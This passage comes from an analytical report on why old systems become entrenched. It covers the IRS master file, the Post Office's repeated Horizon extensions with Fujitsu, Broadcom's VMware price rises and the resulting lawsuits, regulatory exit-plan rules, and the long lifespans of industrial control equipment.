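The change of government in January 2025 interrupted the work again. In March the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. By June it had drafted nine initiatives to replace the 23 programs it had been running.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of what would happen to the old code. On 29 May, congressional staff attended a briefing arranged by the Treasury about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. They heard that the IRS was giving up on modernizing the code and would maintain the old systems, according to a letter from Moore, DelBene and nine other members of Congress (Moore and DelBene, 2025). In June, however, Treasury official Michael Faulkender promised to complete the "vast majority" of modernization within two to three years (Government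 Executive, 2025).

The agency's later work fits Faulkender's account better. According to the IRS plan for fiscal 2027, programmers converted several of the file's "pre-posting" runs to Java, a modern language, and put them into production in fiscal 2025. These are batch programs that prepare transactions before the file records them. AI tools helped improve the new code. In 2026 and 2027 the agency intends to finish converting the pre-posting runs and begin converting account finalization. It expects to spend about $195 million on new development for all its tax account systems in 2027, down from $224 million in 2026.

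The only published target from 2026 is a second-hand report by GovCon Wire, citing Nextgov/FCW, that the IRS expects to decommission the file in 2028. The plan's section on tax accounts gives no retirement date, and the 2027 budget request does not list the master file among its key modernization initiatives. Account finalization has not begun, so 2028 looks optimistic.

The agency also has fewer people to do the work. FedScoop reported that its technology staff grew from 7,091 in October 2021 to 8,504 in October 2024, then fell to 7,135 a year later. According to a later TIGTA count, also reported by FedScoop, 29 percent of the technology staff left between January 2025 and January 2026, and the IRS moved another 13 percent to other jobs against their will. The IRS also lent about 800 employees, most of them from its human resources and technology offices, to the unit that handles amended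 returns, where they first needed 11 weeks of training.

These losses could outlast the pause, because an agency can resume funding in a single budget but needs longer to replace employees who know the old programming languages. The IRS acknowledges that new recruits are increasingly unfamiliar with those languages and that the employees who do know them are eligible to retire.

### Other old federal systems

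The master file is an extreme case, but other federal agencies have also been slow to replace their worst systems. In the 2025 review, GAO scored 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, security risk and operating cost, and picked out 11. It then checked whether the agencies had written down milestones, the work needed, and what would happen to the old system. Three of the 11 systems had plans that covered all of this, six had incomplete plans, and two had none. Seven were already being modernized without a complete plan.

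GAO's 2019 list of ten systems gives a rough base rate for completion. After nearly six years, agencies had finished modernizing three. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, while the last had no date. The seven unfinished systems were between 23 and 59 years old, according to FedScoop. GAO chose the ten because they were in the worst condition, so the figures do not apply to old software in general. They do suggest that an agency with a badly aged, critical system is more likely than not to still have it six years after auditors single it out.

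GAO withholds the systems' names for security reasons. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, points out that the one Treasury system on the 2019 list held taxpayer data, used assembly language and COBOL, and fed many IRS processes. This was very probably the master file. If so, it was among the 69 systems in the 2025 review but not among the 11 worst, though two other Treasury systems were.

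### Funding, management or entrenchment

A skeptic might say that the IRS could have removed the file years ago with steady money and competent managers, and that its age is therefore evidence of bad government rather than entrenchment.

Funding for modernization has been unsteady. In the years when modernization had its own regular appropriation, the IRS could spend only about 10 percent of its technology budget on new work. In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the agency almost $80 billion, and the share for new work rose to between 30 and 35 percent. Congress has since taken back about $54 billion through a series of laws, according to the IRS's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

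But Congress left the $4.8 billion for modernizing business systems alone, and a shortage of money does not explain the delays since 2022. In fiscal 2024, the master file program spent $267 million of its $338 million budget. The IRS told GAO that the reasons were contract changes, unused labor, and spending that it had pushed into the next year. The suspension of the two key projects is weaker evidence, because it came to light in September 2022, a month after the act passed, and no agency can hire programmers in a month.

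Management better explains the earlier delays. The nine-year delay in the second stage followed repeated changes of plan by the IRS. Poor management also affected funding, since the Congressional Research Service (2024) attributes part of the fluctuation to doubts in Congress about whether the IRS could handle such projects. The IRS must also follow procurement rules that the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the agency, considers onerous (FedScoop, January 2026).

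By 2024, however, the program was in better order. The IRS delivered 181 of its 190 modernization projects on time that year, and its plan for the master file met all of GAO's criteria. A new administration still paused the program six months later. The project had run through the elections of 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024, and good planning could not protect it from a change of administration.

Commonwealth Bank replaced a core system of similar age in five years, which suggests that the skeptic is partly right. The bank had one owner with a steady commitment and enough money to keep going when the budget doubled. It could also buy much of what it needed from SAP, whereas nobody sells a ready-made system for US income tax. Nor did it have to reprogram its accounts every year for a new law from Congress. With an equally steady commitment, the IRS would probably have finished years ago, though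 not in five years.

Entrenchment and political instability therefore seem to have made each other worse, in a way that did not depend on a vendor. The file's connections, old code and yearly changes meant that it could not be replaced within one presidency, so each new administration had a chance to stop the work. Each interruption made the remaining work harder, because people who understood the code moved on or retired.

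Replacing the file is also easy to postpone because the main benefit is a lower chance of a breakdown that has not happened yet. The IRS describes the modernization as fundamentally a way to reduce operational risk. Maintaining its tax account systems cost $98 million in 2025, not counting the mainframes they run on. Even if a new system eliminated that entire cost, recovering the $2 billion spent by September 2024 would take about 20 years. A commissioner who delays the project for a year can usually expect the old file to get through another filing season.

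The IRS may soon be unable to keep postponing the file's replacement. About three-quarters of its 2027 technology budget comes from the 2022 act, and the agency expects that money to run out in fiscal 2028. If the file is still in use after that, the IRS will have to pay for the rest of the replacement from its ordinary budget, which also pays to run the old system.

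## The Post Office Horizon contract

Unlike the US tax agency, Britain's Post Office has a supplier to leave, and both sides have wanted to part for years. The Post Office is a state-owned company with about 11,500 branches. Since 1999 the Japanese firm Fujitsu has supplied its branch accounting software, Horizon, which records each sale, bill payment and cash withdrawal and calculates how much money should be in the till. According to *Horizon Replacement Services* (2025), the Post Office's tender for a successor, about 50,000 people use Horizon and it handles nine million customer sessions a week.

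Most branches are small businesses run by subpostmasters. Errors in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from their tills, and the Post Office made them repay it or prosecuted them. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Newswav. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls. At that point the Post Office knew it had to replace the system, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?*, but at the start of 2026 Horizon was still running in branches and still producing discrepancies. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that victims had received more than £1.7 billion in redress by October 2026.

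### Attempts to leave

The Post Office had thought about replacing Horizon before the judgment. Computer Weekly reported in 2015 that the Post Office was considering a system from IBM, and in 2016 that the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, saw "considerable risk" in changing.

The Fujitsu contract was due to expire in March 2023. *IT services* (2021), a Post Office notice from May of that year, describes a plan to leave in stages. Fujitsu would stop running Horizon's data centers and central network by 31 March 2023, and a cloud provider would take over. Fujitsu would support the software itself until March 2024, with an option for one more year, which the Post Office later used. Meanwhile, the Post Office would build its own replacement, New Branch IT.

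The move to the cloud failed, and the board halted it in September 2022. The Post Office's *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) attributes this to "fundamental technical challenges" that the company could not overcome. The Post Office had an interest in describing the problem that way, but Fujitsu's *Change control note, CCN No 1732* (2023) also mentions "lengthy technical issues".

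The Post Office now needed Fujitsu's data centers until its own software was ready, and Fujitsu did not want to run them. Smyth (2023), in *Belfast Data Centre Fortification*, a paper for the Post Office's board, reported that Fujitsu had wanted to leave the contract since 2020 and had offered incentives for an early handover. Fujitsu worried about supporting old hardware and software and about the damage a serious failure would do to its reputation. It would extend the data center contract by only one year, and only if the Post Office paid for upgrades. Smyth warned that the Post Office might have to accept further costs because of the "weakness of our negotiating position".

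The same paper shows that Horizon would have failed the outage test badly. If a critical component had broken beyond repair, branches could have had no trading platform for an indeterminate time. Smyth thought this unlikely, but the Post Office had not yet modeled or costed what it would do if Fujitsu withdrew, and Horizon's replacement was more than two years away even on the Post Office's own schedule.

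New Branch IT then fell behind as well. The Post Office knew of significant delays by October 2023, and it later argued that by then no other supplier could have been ready when the contract expired in March 2025. According to Computer Weekly, costs rose and the project was labelled "unachievable". The Post Office extended the whole Fujitsu agreement to March 2026 and then to March 2027. It also gave up building its own software and looked for a ready-made product, which some insiders had wanted from the beginning.

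### "Cannot be made for technical reasons"

British public bodies normally have to let suppliers compete for their contracts. The Post Office extended the Fujitsu agreement without a competition under an exception, Regulation 72(1)(b) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. As the company describes the rule, it lets a public body buy additional services from its existing contractor if three conditions hold:

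- The body cannot change contractor for economic or technical reasons.
- A change would cause significant inconvenience or substantial duplication of costs.
- The price rises by less than 50 percent of the contract's original value.

The Post Office has relied on this exception five times since 2021. Its most recent notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (November 2025), states that a change of contractor "cannot be made for technical reasons". The reasons the Post Office has given match most of the causes of high exit cost described at the start of this report.

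| Reason the Post Office gave | Source of exit cost |
|---|---|
| Horizon combines banking, financial services, government services, mail and retail in one inflexible system | Interfaces |
| The code is in outdated languages, and a handover could lose know-how | Scarce staff and unwritten rules |
| No product on the market meets all its needs without significant customization | Building a substitute |
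| Moving the data would be difficult | Stored data |
| The business would have to change a great deal at short notice | Retraining |
| It would pay for two operations at once, as well as exit and transition | Certain spending |
| Branches could lose service | Risk of failure |

The list includes every major source except certification, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the Post Office wrote it to satisfy a legal test and used the test's wording.

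The claim that the Post Office cannot switch suppliers is also weaker than it appears. In the summer of 2025 the Post Office invited suppliers to take over Horizon on a "walk in and take over" basis. In November it wrote that it would not be possible simply to hand the system to another supplier. Both statements can be true only if the second is about timing. According to the notice, no new supplier could have taken over before the contract expired on 31 March 2026. The Post Office was probably right, but it had left itself too little time. A public body that starts looking for a new supplier late can therefore meet the technical condition more easily than one that starts early.

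The 50 percent limit puts little pressure on the company either. The Post Office compares each extension separately with the original contract value of about £847 million, so a single extension would have to cost more than £423 million to break the limit. The most expensive so far cost £63 million.

Leaving Horizon takes much more paperwork than staying. The Post Office published its first notice about the replacement on 8 May 2025 and chose suppliers on 21 May 2026. It then had to observe a standstill period, during which a public body may not sign the contract. It withdrew its original assessment of the bids for the new till software, then chose the same bidder again in June. According to the award notice reproduced in Stotles' *Horizon Replacement Services*, the earliest it could then sign that contract was 30 July.

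### What the extensions cost

The Post Office puts the total value of the Fujitsu contract at £2,479 million after the November 2025 extension, almost three times the original £847 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one takes account of inflation and earlier changes to the contract. The total had already reached £2,280 million before the 2021 extension, so the five extensions from 2021 on added £199 million, about 8 percent of the £2,479 million.

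| Notice | Services | Period | £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Software support only | April 2023 to March 2025 | 42.5 |
| April 2023 | Data centers and network | April 2023 to March 2024 | 16.5 |
| November 2023 | Data centers, network and test systems, with new equipment | April 2024 to March 2025 | 36.2 |
| March 2025 | All services, less court support and payments and banking, with £21 million of upgrades | April 2025 to March 2026 | 63 |
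| November 2025 | All remaining services, with £3 million of upgrades | April 2026 to March 2027 | 41 |

The prices in the last column are not directly comparable because the extensions cover different services and some include new equipment. For 2023–24, software support and the data centers together cost about £38 million. The price without upgrades was £42 million for 2025–26 and is £38 million for 2026–27. The 2024–25 price cannot be compared because the Post Office's notice, *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*, does not separate running costs from capital spending.

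The basic yearly price has therefore stayed roughly flat, although Fujitsu now does less for the money. In the March 2025 notice, the Post Office removed Fujitsu's duty to support court cases and prosecutions and ended Fujitsu's delivery of the payment and banking service. Fujitsu did not use its position to raise the basic price sharply, but the upgrades show its power, since the Post Office had to spend at least £24 million over two years on a system it wanted to retire.

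### A new operator for the old software

The Post Office is now using separate contracts to change the company that runs Horizon and to replace the software. Accenture, a consulting firm, will take over Horizon from Fujitsu and keep it running. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Accenture will take on knowledge, ways of working and key people from Fujitsu. The software stays the same in this handover, so branches should notice little and the Post Office avoids retraining 50,000 users. The main burden is transferring the know-how.

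Replacing the software means changing every counter. OneView Commerce will provide the new till system, and Accenture will build the systems behind it. Escher, which makes software for postal services, will supply a tool the Post Office can use to set up the steps of a transaction, such as sending a parcel. In its announcement, *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office promised to introduce the till system in phases, which TSB's failed launch showed to be important.

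Fujitsu's contract now runs to 31 March 2027. According to the November 2025 notice, the handover might need another 6 to 12 months, which would keep Fujitsu until some time between September 2027 and March 2028. When it signed with Accenture, the Post Office promised only that Fujitsu would continue until a formal exit timeline was agreed. The Post Office has also announced an exit timeline for Fujitsu, which would supersede the notice's estimate.

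Horizon itself will probably last much longer. Under the 2025 tender, the contract to run it lasts until June 2031, with options to extend to June 2033 and a further right to continue if the replacement takes longer. The Post Office can also wait up to three years after the till contract takes effect before telling the supplier to start work. If it uses all these options, Horizon will still be in use 34 years after Fujitsu signed the original contract.

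The plan also contradicts one of the arguments for staying with Fujitsu. In 2021 the Post Office argued that a new contractor would mean two transitions within two or three years, with significant risk to the service. It now plans two transitions, from Fujitsu to Accenture and then from Horizon to the new software, although it has several more years to complete them.

The Post Office seems to be leaving Fujitsu for the sake of trust rather than to save money. It estimated the new contract to run Horizon at £269 million, which is £54 million a year over five years or £38 million over seven. That is at least as much as it pays Fujitsu, though the figure includes optional work such as moving Horizon to the cloud. The new till software adds an estimated £141 million. With no yearly saving, the Post Office would never recover its exit cost, and the value of trust is hard to measure in money.

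The Post Office is also taking on new dependencies. It awarded Escher £12 million for the first year's work without a competition, because Escher owns the code. According to D3 Tenders' *Product Journey Engine (PJE) Development and Configuration Services* (2026), Escher has confirmed in writing that it will not let other suppliers develop or configure the tool, except under any escrow arrangement, in which a third party holds a copy of the code. The Post Office recorded that it had no reasonable alternative.

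The Post Office already depends in a similar way on Accenture for part of its back-office technology. In February 2026 it extended that work without a competition, on the grounds that "only Accenture" could do it safely while preparing for another supplier to take over. The Stack asked the Post Office about vendor lock-in and received no answer.

### How much of the delay was poor management

Critics can fault the Post Office's handling of Horizon on several points. The Post Office chose to write its own software when it could have bought a product. It had no costed alternative in January 2023, when part of the Fujitsu contract was about to expire. It learned of serious delays to New Branch IT in October 2023 but did not publish a tender for the replacement until July 2025. In October 2024, it considered dividing Horizon's data centers, network and support among several suppliers (*Horizon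 Services Multi-Sourcing*, 2024).

Most of Fujitsu's extra years seem to come from bad decisions. The current change of operator should take about two to three years, from the notice of May 2025 to between March 2027 and March 2028. If the Post Office had started in January 2020, just after the judgment, the same timetable would have put another company in charge of Horizon by the end of 2022, before the original contract expired. Fujitsu was offering incentives to hand over the work. This estimate assumes that a capable firm would have bid during the pandemic and that Accenture completes its takeover on schedule.

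Bad decisions explain less about why the software is still in use. Two projects to replace it, the cloud migration and New Branch IT, failed within about a year of each other. A better-run company might have avoided one of these failures, but it would still have had to rebuild five kinds of service for 11,500 branches. Even the new plan, with an off-the-shelf product and three specialist suppliers, allows for Horizon to run into the 2030s.

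Entrenchment also made each mistake more expensive. A company with a spare supplier could have dropped the cloud project and used that supplier. After each mistake, the Post Office instead had to ask Fujitsu for another year, on terms that Fujitsu largely set. Managers in every large organization make mistakes, so a system that they must depend on for another year after each one is entrenched in practice, even if perfect managers could have replaced it.

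### Public anger as a test of entrenchment

The Post Office has been under unusually strong pressure to leave Horizon and accept the losses. In January 2024 ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the subpostmasters, and the scandal became a national political issue. The police opened a national investigation, and Fujitsu lost government business. The Post Office still agreed to extend the Horizon contract in November 2024 and again in November 2025.

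Public anger did change some things. The first extension after the drama ended Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions, although the Post Office gave no reason for this in the notice. According to its *Government response*, the UK government has promised up to £483 million over two years for modernization, including new technology and the transfer of Horizon away from Fujitsu. Money and political attention made it easier to start a replacement, but it could not be ready by the next expiry date.

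Some of the victims accept this. Christopher Head, a former subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued for more than £80,000, told Asian Trader that an organization has to maintain its old system until it is satisfied with the new one. He thought the Post Office had particular reason to be cautious. Switching Horizon off at once would have hurt the subpostmasters who still earn their living from it.

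Anger may also have made leaving harder. Smyth suggested that scrutiny from the public inquiry had partly hardened Fujitsu's refusal to stay on, which weakened the Post Office's position while it still needed Fujitsu. The Post Office also has good reason to test new tills for longer than another retailer would, because false shortfalls would repeat the fault that sent innocent people to prison.

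## VMware after the Broadcom takeover, and rules that require an exit

The basic yearly price of running Horizon stayed roughly flat while the Post Office depended on Fujitsu. Prices changed much more for customers of the American software firm VMware after the chipmaker Broadcom bought it for $61 billion in November 2023.

VMware's main product splits a server's processor, memory and disks among several *virtual machines*, each of which acts like a separate computer with its own operating system. AT&T's *Verified Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), which began the phone company's lawsuit against Broadcom, compares this to dividing a large office into smaller ones. AT&T had at least 75,000 virtual machines on about 8,600 servers. Without the software, it would have needed a separate machine for each one.

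Most programs run in a virtual machine without changes, so large companies put almost everything there, from payroll to call centers. They buy backup, storage and security tools that work with VMware and train their staff to use them. Some of the dependence is outside the customer's control. According to CIO Dive, AT&T executive Gordon Mansfield told the court that other suppliers build VMware into products AT&T uses to keep its network running. AT&T would have to work with those suppliers to replace it.

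Moving one virtual machine is often simple. An engineer copies its disk, converts the copy to a rival's format, reconnects it to the network and tests its programs. But a team that moved 100 every working day would need about three years to move all of AT&T's.

### How hold-up works

Economists call it *hold-up* when one side of a deal invests in the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a well-known example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A printer installs a press and prints for one publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost of buying and running the press. No other publisher would pay more than $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to just over $3,500 and the printer will still accept, losing nearly $2,000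 a day.

With business software, the buyer is usually the side at risk. Before signing, a customer can choose among many suppliers. After it has trained its staff and built its systems around one of them, the others are no longer equally good options. Oliver Williamson called this shift a "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). The resulting vendor lock-in gives the supplier power over the customer, and using that power is called hold-up.

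A supplier can raise its price roughly until the savings from leaving would cover the cost of leaving. Until then, a customer that considers only money will complain and stay.

Broadcom's customers tried to rely on two restraints on hold-up that Klein and his colleagues discussed as alternatives to buying the other company. One is a long-term contract that a court will enforce. The other is the prospect of losing future business, which deters a supplier that wants to keep its customers for decades.

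### New licences and higher prices

Before the takeover, many customers held perpetual licences. They paid once to use a version of the software forever, plus a yearly fee for support, which included security fixes and upgrades. In December 2023 Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licences and offered subscriptions instead. It also cut thousands of products to four core offerings, as CIO Dive reported, so customers often had to buy features they didn't want.

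Customers with perpetual licences could keep using the software, but Broadcom would not renew support for AT&T or Tesco unless they bought subscriptions. AT&T told the court that nobody else could provide that support because only Broadcom and VMware had the source code. A large company cannot safely run software for long without security fixes, so a perpetual licence without support was worth much less than it appeared.

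Broadcom later reduced customers' options further in Europe. It withdrew one of its cheaper bundles from some countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Slashdot's *VMware Kills vSphere Foundation In Parts of EMEA*. CISPE (2026), a trade body for cloud providers, says that in January 2026 Broadcom signaled the end of the European program through which those providers sold VMware-based services. CISPE also says that only about 20 of the 1,000 European firms that sold VMware products remain (El Español, *La Justicia europea denuncia la "conducta hostil" de Broadcom*, 2026).

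| Customer | Reported price rise | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1,050 percent (proposed) | Settled on confidential terms |
| Tesco, a British supermarket chain | About 175 percent | Plans to leave by the end of 2027 |
| Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways | From €2.1 million to €4 million a year | Leaving with court-ordered support |
| European cloud providers | More than 1,000 percent | Most have lost the right to sell VMware |

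These figures come mostly from customers in a dispute with Broadcom, and they measure different things. AT&T had been paying only for support on software it already owned, while the subscription also included the software and additional products, so the percentage increase is larger than a like-for-like comparison would show. The Dutch figures are probably the most reliable, since they come from a case that a court decided, and they show the smallest rise. Even so, a price that nearly doubles is hard for a public agency to fit into its budget.

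Broadcom rejects the accusations. It told CIO Dive that subscriptions are standard in the software industry and that VMware had been moving toward them for years before the takeover. In the Tesco case, it disputes that VMware is a dominant platform (Saran, 2026, *Nationwide bets on VCF as Broadcom responds to Tesco*). Some customers are willing to pay, including Nationwide, a British building society that extended its contract for Broadcom's main bundle in June 2026.

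### Money and time in the AT&T case

AT&T's own estimate of its costs does not quite fit the simple theory of hold-up. Susan Johnson, an AT&T executive, told Broadcom in August 2024 that leaving VMware would cost between $40 million and $50 million, and that at the proposed prices the investment would pay off quickly. If so, Broadcom's price increase was larger than the cost of leaving, and the theory predicts that AT&T would have left.

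AT&T could not leave VMware before its support ended. Support was due to end on 8 September 2024, and Broadcom extended it only to 21 October. According to it-daily's *Because of VMware*, Mansfield estimated that choosing an alternative and preparing it for testing could take up to a year, and the whole migration several years. During that time, Broadcom could charge up to the damage AT&T would suffer from running 75,000 virtual machines without support. That damage could have been enormous, because AT&T said the software supported emergency communications for millions of police officers, firefighters and paramedics. A supplier can therefore charge more than the exit cost while the customer is replacing its product, although it will probably lose the customer afterwards.

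Broadcom argued that AT&T was suing to buy time, and pointed out that AT&T had said in writing that it could migrate whenever it wished (IT Brew, *Broadcom claims AT&T lawsuit is intended to buy time to ditch VMware*, 2024). Johnson replied that nothing in her email suggested the move would be "easy, quick or inexpensive". Her reply concerned AT&T's practical ability to leave, whereas Broadcom was describing its formal right to do so.

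AT&T tried to protect itself in August 2022, three months after Broadcom announced the takeover, by signing a contract amendment with VMware that let it renew support for up to two more years at its "sole option". Broadcom refused to honor the renewal, and AT&T went to court less than two weeks before its support was due to end. The case ended in a confidential settlement, according to Loeb's *Broadcom Sued by United Healthcare Over Price Increases for CA Mainframe Software* (2025), so the public does not know what AT&T paid or whether a court would have enforced the clause. UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, brought a similar case over Broadcom's mainframe software less than two weeks before its access expired.

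### Who has left by 2026

There seems to be no reliable count of customers who have left VMware. In a survey of 269 people at organizations that use it, nine out of ten said they were considering alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Девять из десяти клиентов VMware задумались об уходе из-за высоких цен* (2026). Rimini Street, which sells independent software support and would gain if customers left, paid for the survey. Considering a move also doesn't commit a customer to making one, and customers may say they are considering it to get a discount.

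The largest customers have mostly stayed so far. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2025 that more than 90 percent of its 10,000 largest VMware customers had bought the main bundle. *VMware by Broadcom* (Born, 2026) cites a forecast in The Register that Broadcom will lose a significant number of customers by October 2027 but keep its large ones. If that forecast is right, the threat of losing future business would do little to restrain Broadcom, because the customers most likely to leave are smaller ones that it can more easily do without.

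Anexia, a European cloud provider, left VMware quickly. By January 2025, a little over a year after the takeover, it had moved 12,000 virtual machines to a platform it built on KVM, free virtualization software that comes with Linux (Slashdot, *Euro-Cloud Anexia Moves 12,000 VMs Off VMware to Homebrew KVM Platform*). But running such platforms is Anexia's business, so it already employed the people that other customers would have to hire.

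Tesco is a better guide for ordinary companies. In 2021 it bought perpetual licences with support until 2026 and an option to extend that support for four years. After Broadcom refused to continue the support separately, Tesco hired outside firms to maintain the software and began to leave VMware. The Next Web's *Tesco is migrating 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom* gives the end of 2027 as Tesco's deadline. Most of the 40,000 are probably virtual servers. If Tesco still had nearly all of them to move in June 2026, it would have to move about 100 every working day. Outside support gives it time, but those firms lack the source code and can only work around faults in the software.

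### What the courts have decided

Rijkswaterstaat, which uses VMware to manage tunnels, locks and bridges, won the clearest victory. In March 2025 it announced that it would leave VMware within two to three years. Broadcom offered support only until July and would not release the source code to let the agency arrange its own support. The District Court of The Hague found that Broadcom had breached its duty of care and ordered it to provide fixes and technical support for up to two years, according to Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry*. The penalty for refusing is €250,000 a day, up to €25 million.

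The order gives the agency time but leaves it to do the migration itself. In 2022, a court in Oost-Brabant had similarly ordered a supplier to help a customer move to a competitor, although their contract had no exit terms. Vonk and Leemeijer (2023) note in *Vordering in kort geding tot meewerken aan migratie naar nieuwe IT-dienstverlener* that the supplier also could not withhold its help by suspending its obligations. Both rulings were preliminary and made under Dutch law, so a customer elsewhere cannot count on the same result.

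Tesco is claiming more than £100 million from Broadcom in the High Court in London, and the case was still at an early stage in June 2026. The European Commission is looking into claims that Broadcom abuses a dominant position through bundling, excessive prices and unfair terms, and sent the company a formal request for information in February 2026. Broadcom asked the EU's General Court to suspend part of the request, and the court refused on 3 August, according to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*. Broadcom's main challenge to the request is still pending.

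Competition law works slowly compared with a support deadline. Foo reported in *Five cloud business groups urge EU interim measures against Broadcom* that CISPE and four other trade groups asked the Commission in July 2026 for interim measures and a transition period of at least three years. Broadcom answered that large cloud companies fund CISPE, and Microsoft and Amazon are indeed associate members. CISPE has separately asked the General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the takeover. El Español reports that the court has withheld the names of CISPE's supporters from Broadcom in that case because of the risk of retaliation. Dependent customers may therefore be reluctant to complain.

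### Who gained from the dependence

The takeover changed VMware's owner but not how much its customers depended on the software. Verdict reported that CISPE's court filing pointed to Tan's pledge to raise VMware's earnings. Broadcom's target was about $8.5 billion a year within three years. The software had no interests of its own and did nothing to keep its users. Customers' decades of investment benefited a company that had its own aims and that they had no say in choosing.

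A buyer who trusts a supplier should therefore also consider who might own the supplier later. The Dutch government seems to agree, since Digitale Overheid's *Adviesrapport Weerbare Virtualisatie* (2026) cites the VMware takeover and the changed geopolitical situation as reasons for reviewing its virtualization software. AI may complicate this further if models come to have aims of their own.

### Rules that require an exit

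Regulators have begun to require, before any dispute starts, that customers be able to leave their suppliers. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), which took effect on 31 March 2022. A bank or insurer needs a written plan for both a planned exit and a *stressed exit* from each important supplier. In a planned exit, the firm leaves for commercial or strategic reasons and can take its time. In a stressed exit, the supplier has failed or become insolvent. The firm can choose how to leave, for example by moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house, as long as its important services continue. The PRA also suggests temporary measures, such as a contractual right to keep using the technology for a while after the agreement ends.

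Broadcom's treatment of AT&T falls between these two situations. Broadcom was solvent and willing to continue, but only on terms AT&T rejected, and it gave AT&T weeks to decide. A bank that plans for a supplier's bankruptcy and for an orderly departure could still be unprepared when a new owner takes over the supplier and changes its prices.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. For technology services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. It must identify alternatives, work out how to transfer its data, and test and review its plans. Its contract must also include an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service, which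 is close to what Rijkswaterstaat had to get from a judge. AT&T found that a written clause does not guarantee cooperation, but a supplier has a weaker case if it ignores a clause that the law requires.

Under the EU Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, a cloud provider may not require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider must then normally complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer may extend the period once. Providers may currently charge no more than the switching costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for switching. These rights remove the obstacles that a provider creates, such as fees for taking data out. The customer still has to rebuild and test its own systems on the new platform, and that work has made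 up most of the exit cost in the cases so far.

The Data Act also does little for most of VMware's customers. It covers cloud services, but AT&T, Tesco and Rijkswaterstaat are in disputes over software that runs on their own servers. A European cloud provider that sells hosting based on VMware has to help its customers leave, but the act probably doesn't require Broadcom to help that provider leave VMware.

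### Do exit plans work?

There is little public evidence that exit plans work. The rules are new, large suppliers rarely fail, and firms have little reason to publish their tests. There seems to be no published case of a bank making a stressed exit from a major supplier under either the British rules or DORA.

An exit plan may also count as tested without a trial of the move. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019), an earlier set of EU rules, gives an analysis of the costs, resources and time needed for a transfer as an example of a sufficient test. Such an analysis could show a firm that it needs three years, which is useful, but it would not reveal that a converted program fails under heavy load, the kind of fault that TSB discovered only after its launch.

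An accident in Australia came close to testing a stressed exit. In May 2024 Google mistakenly deleted the VMware-based private cloud of UniSuper, a pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The outage began on 2 May, and although UniSuper had backups with another provider, it did not restore all its services until 15 May. It restored them on Google's cloud, with help from Google's engineers. In a stressed exit it would have had to rebuild on an unfamiliar platform without the old supplier's help, which would presumably have taken much longer.

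Neither DORA nor the PRA requires a firm to keep a second supplier's system running, the only arrangement that would make a stressed exit quick. An exit plan can still save time. By Mansfield's estimate, AT&T could have started moving its 75,000 machines up to a year sooner if it had already chosen and tested an alternative when Broadcom's offer arrived.

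## Industrial control systems in plants, power grids and railways

AT&T could copy a virtual machine to a rival's platform and test the copy while the original kept running. Engineers rarely have that option with the computers that control a power station, a chemical plant or a railway, because there is usually only one set of machinery for the computers to run.

In an industrial control system, sensors measure things such as temperature, pressure or the position of a train. A *controller*, a small and rugged computer, reads the sensors, runs a short program and sends commands to motors, valves or switches, often many times a second. The controller on a water tank might open a valve when the level falls below two meters and close it when the level reaches four. People supervise the controllers from *operator stations*, screens that show the readings and accept new settings, often on ordinary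 Windows computers. Operators in one control room may supervise hundreds of electricity substations this way.

Many dangerous processes also have a separate *safety system* with its own sensors and controllers. It shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit, even if the main controller has failed or an operator has made a mistake. Engineers keep the safety system and the main controller separate so that one fault cannot disable both. *CI Fortify* (2025), cyber security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, lists a 2017 attack in which malware called Triton targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Security agencies call all this equipment *operational technology*, to distinguish it from the information technology in offices.

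### Why control equipment outlives office computers

Replacing an industrial controller takes much more work than replacing an office laptop. An engineer has to reconnect every sensor and motor, adjust the program to the behavior of the particular furnace or pump, and test the result on the real machine. The machine may last 40 years, and its owner has little reason to replace a working controller before then.

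The work also has to wait until the equipment stops. A refinery may run for years between planned shutdowns, and American nuclear reactors normally stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Railways have a few hours at night and an occasional weekend. In the summer of 2026 BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, needed a 55-hour weekend to lay about nine miles of cable for new train controls. It ran trains on one track while crews worked on the other. A project that misses its window has to wait for the next one, as the IRS does when it misses the gap between filing seasons.

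### Safety certification

Before a safety system goes into service, engineers have to show how likely it is to work when needed. Suppose a pressure switch develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average, and staff test it every two years. A fault can occur at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for one year on average. The switch is therefore out of action about one five-hundredth of the time. If the pressure rises too high once in ten years, the switch will fail to stop it about once in 5,000 years.

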